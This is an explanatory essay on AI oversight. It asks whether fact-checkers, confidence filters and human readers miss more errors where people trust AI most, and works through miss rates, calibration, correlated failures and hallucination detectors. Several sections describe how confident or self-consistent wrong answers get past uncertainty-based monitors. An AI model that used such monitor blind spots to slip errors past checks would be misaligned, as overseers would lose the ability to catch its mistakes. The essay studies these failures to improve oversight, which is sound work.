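# Oversight failures in the situations where people trust AI most

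## The question and the terms it needs

Oversight of AI systems means checking what they produce and catching errors before they do harm. Fact-checking tools, filters for dangerous content, and AI models that grade the work of other models do part of the checking. The rest is left to the person who reads the answer, who may not check it. Every one of these checks misses some errors. An error that the software misses does little damage if the reader was going to look up the answer anyway, but if the reader was going to act on it at once, no other check remains to prevent the harm. The question is whether missed errors are concentrated in the cases that people are least inclined to check for themselves: familiar topics, confident answers and common tasks.

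Google's AI Overviews, the summaries a language model writes at the top of search results, have produced errors of both sorts. In 2024, soon after the feature reached all US users, people shared screenshots of one overview that suggested using glue to keep cheese on pizza and another that used a satirical article to answer "How many rocks should I eat?" Readers could see at a glance that something was wrong. Many of the screenshots were fake, but Google's post *AI Overviews* attributed the genuine cases mostly to rare queries and listed fixes, including better detection of nonsensical questions.

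In September 2026 a woman in Kodiak, Alaska, searched for "Alaska snipe season". Google's AI overview gave the opening date as September 1, which is right for some regions of Alaska but wrong for Kodiak. She shot three birds, learned afterwards that the general waterfowl season did not begin until October 8, and turned herself in to a wildlife officer, whose own search returned much the same answer (Wilkins, 2026, *Woman Calls Police on Herself*). The authorities cited her (Brooks, 2026, *Misleading Google AI instructions cause Kodiak woman to be cited*). The question was routine, and nothing about the date looked odd. Some hunters in Minnesota have admitted to looking up zones and season dates with AI instead of the official regulations (Runberg, 2026, *Minnesota DNR cautions hunters, anglers to avoid AI for researching season info*).

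### Monitors and their mistakes

A monitor is a person, a piece of software or another model that checks an AI system's output. A hunter who checks the date against the state's regulations is acting as a monitor.

A monitor's miss rate is the share of real errors that it fails to flag. If ten overviews give a wrong opening date and a fact-checking tool flags seven of them, its miss rate is 30%. Papers more often report the complement, called recall or the true positive rate. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark for tools that detect hallucinations (statements that a model has made up), defines recall as TP/(TP + FN), where TP counts the errors caught and FN the errors missed. The miss rate is FN/(TP + FN). Its denominator includes errors that nobody flagged, so measuring it requires someone who knows the right answers independently of the monitor. Miss rates are therefore hard to measure, and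 outside the laboratory it is often impossible.

A false positive is an alarm about an output that was fine, as when the tool flags a correct season date. The false positive rate and the miss rate should be read together, because a monitor that flags everything has a miss rate of zero and is useless. A monitor that raises fewer false alarms may also have started to miss more, so both rates are needed to tell whether it has improved. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026), a study of monitors for AI agents on long tasks, tests them on equal numbers of cases that do and do not call for an alert. False alarms also use up the attention of whoever has to read them.

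Some researchers combine both rates into one figure, balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to catching errors and to leaving correct outputs alone. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) uses it for AI monitors that look for the first false step in a chain of reasoning. The study also uses a stricter measure that counts flagging the wrong step as a failure, the same as flagging nothing. Because studies may define a catch differently, comparing their miss rates directly is risky.

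Many automatic monitors produce a score, and someone picks the threshold above which the score becomes an alarm. A lower threshold gives fewer misses but more false positives. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes a monitor's performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that the monitor scores a random error higher than a random correct output. A monitor with an AUROC of 0.9 would give a wrong season date a higher score than a right one nine times in ten. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1.0 is perfect.

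Calibration is agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 90% confidence, nine in ten of them are correct. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom and Weigang (2026) audit models that pick from a list of options and attach a probability. They stress that calibration describes groups of answers and doesn't guarantee that any single one is correct. Calibration can also differ between groups. For one commercial model, a confidence cut-off set on English text to deliver 95% accuracy reached that accuracy in only 8 of 51 other locales.

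A model can have perfect calibration and an AUROC no better than chance, or a perfect AUROC and poor calibration. A model that is right 80% of the time and attaches "80%" to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone find the wrong answers. *CALIBER* (2026), a paper on confidence in reasoning models, warns of this case. The AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones by that confidence is 0.5, the value at which, according to *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026), confidence cannot distinguish correct decisions from errors. In contrast, a model that states 99% on every right answer and 95% on every wrong one separates them perfectly but is far too confident about its mistakes. In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues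 (2026) criticize earlier work on their problem for measuring mostly how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones and neglecting calibration. This omission matters for oversight because a reader who sees "95%" has no list of other answers to rank it against.

### Why an average is not enough

Suppose two monitors each face 100 errors and miss 20. The first misses a fifth of every kind of error. The second catches every absurd answer but misses 20 wrong season dates. Both have a miss rate of 20%, because the rate depends only on how many errors are missed. The second monitor has a blind spot, a kind of case in which its miss rate is well above its average, and nobody could find it from the average alone. AUROC has the same weakness. It averages over random pairs, so a test set full of absurd errors will make a detector that fails on routine ones look better than it is.

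Vision researchers met this problem when they compared image classifiers with people. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) proposed a measure called error consistency, which measures whether two decision makers get the same cases right and wrong more often than expected by chance. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) points out that error consistency can take every value from −1 to 1 only when the two accuracies are equal, so equal accuracy constrains the overlap least. Oversight has the same structure when a tool and then a user check the same answer. Even if we know that each catches 80% of errors, we don't know whether the user would catch the ones the tool misses.

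### Trust, reliance and stakes

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes trust as a user's subjective, overall impression of a system, and reliance as observable behaviour in each case. The two are loosely connected. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, note that trust guides the intention to rely on a system, but that people also rely on one to save time or reduce their workload. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a study of health questions put to language models, cites experiments in which the complexity and uncertainty of a task changed how much people relied on an AI system but not how much they trusted it.

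A questionnaire about trust could miss the variation that matters for oversight. The better measure is reliance, defined narrowly as acting on an output without checking it. For example, a hunter might go out on the date given in an AI overview without opening the regulations.

Reliance in this sense is not in itself a mistake. Acting on a correct answer without checking it saves time, and Ibrahim and colleagues reserve the word "overreliance" for cases such as accepting a wrong output. Reliance also differs from agreement. A hunter who already believed that the season opened on September 1 may agree with the AI, but would have gone out anyway. Experimenters separate the two by asking people for their own answer first and counting how often they drop it for the AI's, or by tracking whether they click through to the sources. The second measure is closer to the definition used here.

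Stakes are the harm that would result from acting on a given wrong output. A wrong film time can spoil someone's evening, while a wrong answer about a mountain route can do far more harm. Williams (2026), in *Hikers who used AI to plan trip had to be rescued*, reports on three novices who needed rescue from Mount Shasta after planning their trip with help from Google's Gemini. Stakes may also affect reliance. Ibrahim and colleagues list expected payoffs as one influence on reliance, along with how accurate people think the model is and how accurate they think they are. If people check more when the stakes are higher, the errors they miss by not checking will tend to be less harmful.

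### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The worry about misplaced oversight can mean any of the following:

- (a) AI systems make errors more often where trust is high.
- (b) Once a system has made an error, monitors are more likely to miss it where trust is high.
- (c) The harm from missed errors concentrates where trust is high, in the sense that high-trust cases account for a larger share of that harm than of all outputs.

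Claim (b) is true almost by definition if the monitor is a user who acts without checking, since that user flags nothing. It is a substantive claim about other monitors, such as a detector or a second reviewer, and about people who do check an answer but may check less carefully when they expect it to be right.

Harm in any class of cases depends on how often the system errs, how many of the errors get past the monitors, how often people act on those errors, and how much harm each such action does. Claim (a) concerns only the error rate, so (c) can hold while (a) is false. Suppose an AI system errs half as often on routine questions as on strange ones, but its routine errors are three times as likely to get through and be acted on. Routine questions then lead to 50% more harm per answer, if each error acted on is equally harmful. High accuracy may even contribute to this, since people have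 little reason to keep checking a source that is nearly always right.

Claim (c) can also be true without (b). Even if a detector misses the same share of errors everywhere, the missed errors do more harm where nobody checks the work afterward. Nor does (b) guarantee (c), since a monitor might miss nearly all the wording mistakes in everyday emails without much harm. Claim (a) would call for a better model and (b) for a better monitor. But if (c) is true only because people rely on the AI more in some situations, raising the monitor's average performance may do little unless it improves in those situations.

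### Stand-ins for trust

Most tests of monitors don't record what users did with the outputs, so some feature of the case that plausibly goes with reliance often has to stand in for it. Three features recur: a familiar topic, a confident output and a common task. People may expect an AI system to know a familiar topic well. Confident wording gives them no cue to stop, and Ibrahim and colleagues cite research in which people took plain, unhedged statements as confident assertions. Earlier successes on a common task can make relying on the system a habit.

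These features can easily occur separately. A rare topic can get a confident answer, as when Google's search page displayed an overview for how many rocks to eat, a question practically nobody had asked. A common task can have low stakes, as rewording a message usually does. Familiarity is also ambiguous. A topic may be familiar to the user, who can then more easily spot a mistake, or well covered in the model's training data, which makes mistakes less likely but doesn't help the user spot them.

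Whether a case counts as "common" depends on how finely the cases are sorted. Many people ask when a hunting season opens, but few ask about snipe in Kodiak. People may trust AI on the broad kind of question while its errors occur in unusual instances of it. In that case, a study that sorts by broad kind will get a different answer from one that sorts by exact query. A result for one stand-in for reliance is no evidence about the others until someone shows that they are correlated, and all of them are weaker evidence than reliance itself.

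### What would count against each claim

Evidence against (a) would be an error rate, measured in outputs from ordinary use, that stays flat or falls as reliance rises. Google's statement that the odd overviews came mostly from uncommon queries is weak evidence of this, because the company was defending its product and the errors it was explaining had come to light because users found them ridiculous. A less ridiculous error, such as a wrong date for snipe, would probably not have spread widely.

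With confidence as the stand-in, claim (a) compares the share of confident answers that are wrong with the share of hesitant answers that are wrong. This is easy to confuse with the share of wrong answers that were confident. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question-answering systems from six labs, found that the models had stated 120 of 167 wrong answers with confidence of 80 or more out of 100. A reader would get little warning of these errors, but the models routinely reported confidence above 90 on right answers as well as wrong ones. Where confidence separates right from wrong even moderately well, a smaller share of confident answers than of hesitant ones is wrong, and (a) fails on this stand-in. Brom and Weigang's models, with AUROCs from 0.80 to 0.96, are a narrow example.

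Testing (b) requires errors that the researcher knows about beforehand. Collections of user complaints cannot be used for this because they contain only errors that somebody caught. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest controlled studies with planted errors, and curves that plot how often people rely on answers against how often the answers are correct. The planted errors have to be equally hard to spot in both settings, or the experiment will measure their subtlety instead of the effect of trust. If the miss rate is no higher in the high-trust cases, that would count against the claim.

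Claim (c) would fail if high-trust cases produced no more than their share of the harm, either because people check when the stakes are high or because the tasks they leave unchecked are mostly trivial. A long list of incidents from routine use would not establish the claim, since most use may be routine, and a short list could mean that errors went unnoticed. The hunter in Kodiak reported herself, but if she had never learned the right date, there would be no record of her three snipe.

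## Why missed errors might gather where trust is high

To combine the four factors that determine harm, sort an AI system's answers into situations, such as familiar and unfamiliar questions. For each situation, multiply the factors together and then by its share of all answers, which already partly reflects trust, since people choose which questions to bring to a model. The sum of the products is the expected harm per answer:

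harm = Σ (share of use × error rate × miss rate × reliance × stakes)

An evaluator who knows only the average of each factor might multiply the averages instead. That leaves out the way the factors vary together. Suppose for now that every error does the same harm if someone acts on it, and take averages over errors. Then

average of (miss rate × reliance) = average miss rate × average reliance + covariance

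The covariance is positive when the monitor misses more errors where people rely on the AI more, and negative when it misses fewer there. It is zero if either the miss rate or reliance is the same everywhere. So if people acted on every answer they got, an evaluator would need only the average miss rate.

### A worked example

Suppose an AI system gives 1,000 answers, 800 to familiar questions and 200 to unfamiliar ones. It gets 5% of the familiar questions wrong and 30% of the unfamiliar ones. Monitor A catches 30% of the errors on familiar questions and 80% of those on unfamiliar ones. People rely on 90% of the familiar answers and 40% of the unfamiliar ones, whether or not the answers are right.

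| | Familiar | Unfamiliar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Errors | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Errors that Monitor A misses | 28 | 12 | 40 |
| Missed errors that people act on | 25.2 | 4.8 | 30 |

Familiar questions produce 40% of the errors and 84% of the harm. Monitor A misses 40% of all errors, and people rely on 60% of the wrong answers (36 of the 40 familiar ones and 24 of the 60 unfamiliar ones). An evaluator who treated misses and reliance as independent would predict 100 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 24 acted-on errors. The true figure is 30, and the covariance between misses and reliance accounts for the other six. With two groups, the covariance is the product of their shares of the errors, the difference in their miss rates, and the difference in their reliance rates: 0.4 × 0.6 × (0.7 − 0.2) × (0.9 − 0.4) = 0.06, or six per 100 errors.

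These averages have to be taken over the errors alone. Average reliance over all 1,000 answers is 80%, which would give 32 acted-on errors. That is too high, because people rely less on the unfamiliar questions, where most of the errors are.

In this example, errors are rarer where trust is high, so claim (a) is false, but monitors miss more of them there, so claim (b) is true. Claim (c), about the concentration of harm, is only barely true, since familiar questions make up 80% of the answers and 84% of the harm. If the monitor missed 40% of the errors in both groups, people would act on 24 errors, 60% of them on familiar questions, and claim (c) would be false.

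These numbers are invented, and miss rates and reliance need not rise together in practice, but at least three mechanisms could make them do so.

### Filters that use confidence

Suppose a company sends the least confident tenth of its model's answers to human reviewers and releases the rest unchecked. The reviewers can correct errors in the answers they see, so almost every error that reaches the public is in a confident answer. If readers check confident answers less, they are most likely to act on the errors that the reviewers never saw.

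A filter that selects a model's least confident answers for review can work well and still miss most of the errors. *Finding Errors Is Not Enough* (2026) examines models that judge the sentiment of a text towards a particular person or organization. On one dataset, the models got 13.2% of all cases wrong, but 42.2% of the tenth they were least confident about. Reviewing that tenth is a good use of time, but it contains only about 32% of the errors, and the filter would release the other 68%. On a second dataset, the least confident tenth contained about 44% of the errors.

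Better estimates of confidence help. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) tests this on reasoning and agent tasks, comparing an estimate based on experience with the confidence that models state in words. Among the tenth of attempts rated most confident, 2% failed with the new estimate, against 10% with stated confidence. But the fifth rated least confident contained only half of all errors, up from 45% with stated confidence, so a reviewer who checked only that fifth would miss the other half.

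This mechanism doesn't add errors. In the sentiment example, the error rate among released cases would fall from 13% to about 10%. The mechanism produces a covariance only if readers can tell how confident the model is, through the wording or a displayed score, and this affects whether they check. If every answer sounds equally sure, people will rely on the low-confidence ones as much as the high-confidence ones.

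### Shared cues

Checking a claim against the world takes time, so monitoring software and readers may both rely partly on whether an answer is fluent, sounds sure and fits expectations. Both may then catch a clumsy or absurd error, but a fluent and plausible one can get past the monitor and give the reader no reason to look further. This can happen even if neither influences the other, as long as both respond to the same features of the answer.

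Sharing those features would do no harm if they tracked correctness perfectly. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, found that the features of an explanation that people trusted differed from those that predicted whether the AI was right. Teams that started with the right answer gave it up for a wrong AI answer 1.7% of the time, but more than 10% of the time when two AI systems agreed on the wrong answer. A monitor that compared the two systems would have raised no alarm in those cases. Still, teams were misled less often than they passed up correct help, which they did in 3.9% of the cases where it was available.

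Seeing a model's answer can also make a person's errors depend on the model's. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), showing people a model's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model had got right. On questions it had got wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and not statistically significant. Some difference is expected because the list is less likely to contain the right answer when the model's first choice is wrong. But the difference did not appear when people worked on parts of a problem without seeing the model's answers, which suggests that seeing the answers was part of the cause. The experiment used 122 questions on which the model had low confidence, so it is weak evidence about confident errors.

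### A good record

People who check a new system that is nearly always right learn that checking takes time and turns up few errors. They will probably stop checking first on the kinds of question where the system has done best. Errors on those questions are rare, but people will no longer be checking for them.

Checking a more reliable AI less often can be a sensible choice for each person. A check is worth making if the chance that it finds an error, times the harm it would prevent, outweighs the effort it takes. When the error rate falls from 5% to 1%, the stakes have to be five times as high to justify the same check. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* points out that users may do better by following every suggestion of an accurate system, even though they are no longer telling good advice from bad. Ibrahim and colleagues describe overreliance as typically unintentional. They add that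 interfaces without friction, and organizations that treat AI as an authority, can signal that oversight is unnecessary.

A good record could also lower total harm. Suppose the error rate falls from 5% to 1% while reliance rises from 50% to 100%. With the same miss rate and stakes, people act on 60% fewer errors, even though they have stopped checking.

A good record alone raises reliance without changing how an automatic monitor performs. For the covariance to be positive, the monitor must also do badly on the errors that remain in the trusted situations. Repairs could have this effect, because developers fix the errors that users, testers and monitors notice, and a heavily used task gives them many chances to notice. The remaining errors will tend to be hard for everybody to see. If the monitor is a human reviewer, a good record can also raise the miss rate directly, since someone who has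 approved hundreds of good answers may only skim the next one.

### Lessons from redundant software

Software engineers studied the same problem in the 1980s. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification without talking to each other, and the system runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. If each version failed on one input in a thousand, independently of the others, two given versions would fail together on one input in a million.

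Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that independent development does not justify this calculation. They imagined a large population of programmers and defined a function, here written θ(x), as the proportion whose programs would fail on input x. Pick two programs at random. On a fixed input x, each fails with probability θ(x) regardless of the other, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Then pick the input at random too, according to how often it comes up in use. The chance that both programs fail is the average of θ(x)², which works out as

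E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term on the right is the prediction under independence. The second is the variance in difficulty across inputs, which is positive unless all inputs are equally hard. If one program has failed, the input was probably hard, so the other program is more likely to have failed too.

*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives a small example in which a randomly chosen program fails on 0.58% of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on about 0.003% of inputs. They actually fail together on 0.37%, because most of the programs fail on the same few inputs. When one program fails, the other also fails 64% of the time. Adding more versions also helps less than it would if failures were independent. For one hypothetical distribution of difficulty, Eckhardt and Lee found that getting the failure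 probability below one in a billion would take 17 versions instead of five. On inputs where more than half the population of programs fails, adding versions makes the majority vote more likely to be wrong.

Knight and Leveson directly tested whether separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 programs to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs, and 23 of them succeeded on more than 99.9%. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as would be expected if they failed independently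 (127, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?*, 2026). Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs, and some of these shared faults were ordinary lapses of reasoning. For example, more than one programmer tested whether three points lie on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero, forgetting about 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of the problem might be harder for everyone, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. They also suggested that compilers and testing might catch the faults peculiar to one program but leave the common misconceptions behind. The second explanation resembles what a confidence filter does to errors. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* later modelled how debugging makes each program more reliable but may make the programs'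 remaining failures more alike.

A second check still helps when failures are correlated, but less than multiplying the failure rates would suggest. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini note that three-program systems built from the Knight–Leveson versions were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with programs written by AI. They found shared failures on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent, yet voting among three programs cut the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131. On a wider set of programming problems, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found that voting gave a little over 40% of the improvement possible with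 independent failures.

### From two programs to a monitor and a user

Eckhardt and Lee's two programs come from the same population, so the same inputs are hard for both. A monitor and a user may find different things hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, covered this case by letting two teams use different methods, A and B, each with its own difficulty function. The variance then becomes a covariance:

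E[θA × θB] = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

If the inputs that are hard for A tend to be easy for B, the covariance is negative and the pair does better than it would if A and B failed independently. When θA is the monitor's miss rate on an error and θB is the chance that the user acts on that error, this becomes the formula for Monitor A. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses the same algebra for two AI models that check the same claims. *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) studies a person and a computer aid that read X-ray films together.

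The older theory supports the worry about trust less than it may seem to. Two checks of the same kind tend to miss the same errors whenever some errors are harder to catch than others. With two different kinds of check, the correlation between their misses could be positive or negative, and it has to be measured. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini thought a positive correlation was likely in practice, and that nobody could yet justify assuming a negative one for a real system.

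### When the argument fails

Negative covariances do occur. In *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) applied the theory to two ways of finding faults in a single program, which is closer to oversight than writing the program twice. They used data from an experiment in which 27 students inspected railway signalling code and 36 others tested how it behaved. The experiment used two programs, each with eight planted faults.

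In one program, 94% of the testers missed a fault that only 15% of the inspectors missed, while 81% of the inspectors missed another that most testers found. The covariance between the two methods' miss rates across faults was −0.038, so an inspection followed by a test would miss 17.9% of the faults, compared with 21.7% if the two methods' misses were independent. In the other program, the covariance was +0.004, and the two methods together would miss 19.9%, compared with 19.4% under independence. With only eight faults in each program, the sign of the covariance may well depend on which faults the experimenters planted.

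Inspectors and testers looked at different evidence, and a monitor of AI answers can also check evidence other than the answer itself. If a tool looks up a hunting date in the state's regulations, its miss rate depends on whether it finds the right rule and applies it to the right place, not on how confident or fluent the answer is. Familiar topics may even be easier for such a tool, because more has been written about them. If Monitor A's two catch rates were swapped, so that it did best on familiar questions, the covariance would change from +0.06 to −0.06. But the evidence has to be independent of the answer. A second search added little protection when the wildlife officer in Kodiak looked up the snipe season and got much the same wrong date.

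The other way to avoid this problem is to check more when more is at stake. Suppose that one in ten of Monitor A's 28 missed errors on familiar questions could do serious harm. At the usual 90% reliance, people would act on about 2.5 of these. If they recognized the danger and relied on only 20% of such answers, they would act on about 0.6. Most of the errors people acted on would still concern familiar questions, but most would be trivial. This works only if people can tell beforehand which answers could do serious harm if wrong.

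Claim (c) can also fail because the stakes differ, even if checking and the monitor's blind spot stay the same. If acting on an error did 1.5 times as much harm when the question was unfamiliar as when it was familiar, the share of harm from familiar questions in the Monitor A example would fall from 84% to 78%, which is less than their share of the answers.

How an evaluator groups the cases also matters, because the harm sum treats the monitor missing an error and people relying on it as unrelated within each situation. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they sorted the 16 railway faults into two classes and gave every fault in a class the same difficulty. The estimated covariance between inspecting and testing barely changed, but the estimated share of faults that two rounds of inspection would miss fell from 24.4% to 20.7%, because averaging hid the hardest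 faults in each class. An evaluator who puts all "familiar questions" in one group could likewise overlook a small set of errors that the monitor nearly always misses and people nearly always believe.

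## Fact-checking tools and confident wrong answers

Many hallucination detectors look for signs of uncertainty in the model that wrote the answer instead of checking its claims against a source. They can therefore miss a wrong answer that shows no such signs.

### What each detector measures

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability and picks one. The simplest error detector flags an answer if its tokens had low probabilities, so it can't flag an error to which the model gave a high probability.

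Another method is to prompt the model to rate its confidence in its answer. The model can give a number, or it can judge whether the answer is true, in which case the detector uses the probability of the token "True". This method misses any error that the model rates as correct, and it is useless if the model gives every answer the same confidence.

Repeated sampling puts the same question to the model several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and flags answers that don't recur. SelfCheckGPT is a well-known version. Semantic entropy, another version, first groups the sampled answers by meaning, so that "September 1" and "the first of September" count as one answer. If a share p of the samples falls into each group, the entropy is

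entropy = −Σ p × log p

Semantic entropy is zero when every sample means the same thing, and it grows as the samples spread over more groups with different meanings. If a model gave the wrong start date for the Kodiak snipe season, September 1, every time, the entropy would be zero, just as it would be if the model always gave the right date. Taking more samples would not reveal the error.

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while producing an answer. Researchers train it on answers they have marked as right or wrong. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) found that probes flagged invented names, dates and citations in long answers far better than methods based on uncertainty. Probes miss errors whose activations look like those of correct answers, and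 outsiders can't use them on commercial models whose internals are closed.

The last approach is to check the answer against an outside source. This misses an error if the source doesn't cover the point, contains the same mistake or describes a different case.

### Errors that a model repeats

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much detectors' performance depends on whether a model repeats its wrong answers. They took wrong answers from four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on one set of science questions and one of trivia, and sampled 15 more answers to each question. If all 15 meant the same as the original, they classed the error as self-consistent. They then tested how well each detector could tell correct answers from self-consistent errors and, separately, from errors that varied.

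| Detector | AUROC, repeated errors | AUROC, varying errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| Model's judgment of its own answer | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Probe, trained on similar questions | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |

Semantic entropy did about as well as guessing on repeated errors, or worse. This is largely because the researchers selected these errors for their lack of variation, and correct answers could hardly vary less. The other rows are more informative because those detectors don't measure variation, yet they all did worse on repeated errors too. Probes held up best, and adding the activations of a second model reading the same answer raised their AUROC on repeated errors to between 0.81 and 0.93.

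In *The Detectability Gap*, Darshan and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the circularity. They sampled three answers to each question from each of four models and called an error repeated if at least two of the three agreed. Disagreement between samples separated varying errors from correct answers with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.96, compared with 0.34 to 0.55 for separating repeated errors from correct answers. When they instead scored the answers by how much the full responses varied in wording or meaning, the gap in AUROC shrank to between 0.08 and 0.29 but remained in all 12 combinations of model and question set.

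Two of the four models write by gradually filling in a masked text, so the researchers could build a detector for them that used only the history of a single answer. Repeated errors were again harder to detect in all six tests, although the difference was statistically significant in only four. The AUROC on repeated errors was between 0.60 and 0.79, so the detector still identified them better than chance.

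Darshan and colleagues also report miss rates for a fuller detector on one model, with the threshold set to allow at most 30% false positives. On trivia questions, it missed 42% of repeated errors and 8% of varying ones. The corresponding rates were 37% and 15% on a second question set, and 16% and 6% on a third. Some of the difference is circular here too, because this detector did use agreement between samples.

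Whether an error repeats depends on the model as well as the question. When asked for Charles Dickens's last, unfinished novel, one model answered *Bleak House* three times, while another gave three different wrong answers. Of the 347 questions that both models failed, the first model alone repeated its error on 181, and the second alone did so on 17. Across all four models, repeated errors made up between 16% and 77% of each model's errors, and a stricter test of whether two answers mean the same thing lowered the share in every case. The share of errors that repeated sampling will miss therefore depends on both the model and the test used to compare answers.

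### Errors on questions the model can answer

A model might repeat an error because it learned something false. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, excluded such cases by asking each question six times and keeping it only if the model answered correctly every time. They then asked the remaining questions again with a different introduction. In one version, a child wanted help with a school project. In another, "Alice" put test questions to "Bob", a weaker student who only needed to pass. If the model now gave a wrong answer, the researchers measured its certainty by token probability, the gap in probability between the top two tokens, and semantic entropy.

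The threshold for each measure was the one that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the errors were on the "certain" side of it. Training models to follow instructions made the problem worse. About 20% of these errors had a probability of at least 0.5 in the base version of the model Mistral, and at least 0.9 in the instruction-trained version. The same confident errors also tended to appear under both introductions. For one Llama model on trivia questions, the two sets of confident errors overlapped by 27%, compared with under 4% for random sets of errors of the same size.

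The story about Bob is close to an instruction to play a poor student, which weakens the evidence. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by an overlapping team, used 56 prompts that were more natural and that human raters judged neutral. With a sample of these prompts, three models gave wrong answers to between 4% and 11% of the questions they could otherwise answer correctly. Even telling a model to be accurate could change a right answer to a wrong one. After such an instruction, a Llama model changed its answer for Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox. Across the full set of natural prompts, 9% to 43% of the errors were high-certainty, depending on the model, the questions and the measure.

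These percentages are shares of errors, not of confident answers. When certainty is measured by token probability, they imply that Mistral made confident errors on roughly 1% of the trivia questions it could answer, and on roughly 4% of those in a second set. Correct answers were more certain overall, so the findings don't support claim (a), that errors are more frequent where confidence is high, but they are relevant to claim (b), that monitors miss more of the errors there. In *HACK*, the methods based on certainty did well across all answers but caught a much smaller share of the high-certainty errors. This too is partly because the researchers selected those errors for certainty. Probes lost little accuracy on the same errors, and training them on more such examples helped slightly.

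Models can also fail to apply facts they have. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) introduces Scientist QA, a set of 2,925 questions. Each names two similar scientists and gives a description that fits both, except for one fact that rules out one of them. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37% across eight configurations of GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek models. The researchers also asked about the deciding fact directly, once for each scientist. In 36% to 80% of the cases where a model chose the wrong scientist, depending on the configuration, it had answered both of these direct questions correctly.

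On answers from a smaller Llama model, three detectors that read internal activations reached AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.66, and three based on uncertainty, including SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy, reached 0.53 to 0.58. A checker that received the true profiles of both scientists and weighed them against each other reached 0.987. A one-sided version reached only 0.809, so having the evidence was not enough by itself.

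Hu and colleagues caution that the checker had information the other detectors lacked. When the eight model configurations received the same profiles before answering, six made no errors and the worst had an error rate of 3.4%. The result therefore shows the value of good evidence more than the value of the checking tool. Outside the laboratory, a tool would first have to find the right profiles.

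### Errors that are confident only in words

*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, 2026) audits the widely used language model that Apple lets outside developers build into their apps. The model has about 3 billion parameters and runs on the user's own device, typically with no further check on its output. On factual questions, its stated confidence averaged 98.8 out of 100 and was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.47).

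The researchers collected 3,019 short answers with a stated confidence of at least 80, of which 2,161 were wrong. They measured 15 features that a user could see, including length, readability, hedging and stated confidence, and trained a classifier to predict from these whether an answer was right. Its AUROC was 0.55, and a more flexible classifier reached 0.57. On three other small models the AUROCs ranged from 0.54 to 0.64, so Apple's model was not unusual in this respect.

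A user who knows the subject may still notice that an answer is wrong, but someone who can judge only by the answer's form would have almost no warning. The audit had no human participants, so it did not test how people interpret confidence.

Yet repeated sampling caught most of these errors. The researchers sampled five answers to each question and withheld the response if the five disagreed too much. On 76 questions with a false premise, such as those about something that doesn't exist, the rate of confident made-up answers fell from 75% to 2.6%. On 103 ordinary factual questions, confident errors fell from 57% to 5%.

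A major drawback was that the system now answered only 28% of the factual questions. The reported percentages imply that it withheld 54 of 59 wrong answers (a miss rate of 8%) but also 20 of 44 right ones (a false positive rate of 45%). A developer could loosen the threshold, which would let through more answers, both right and wrong.

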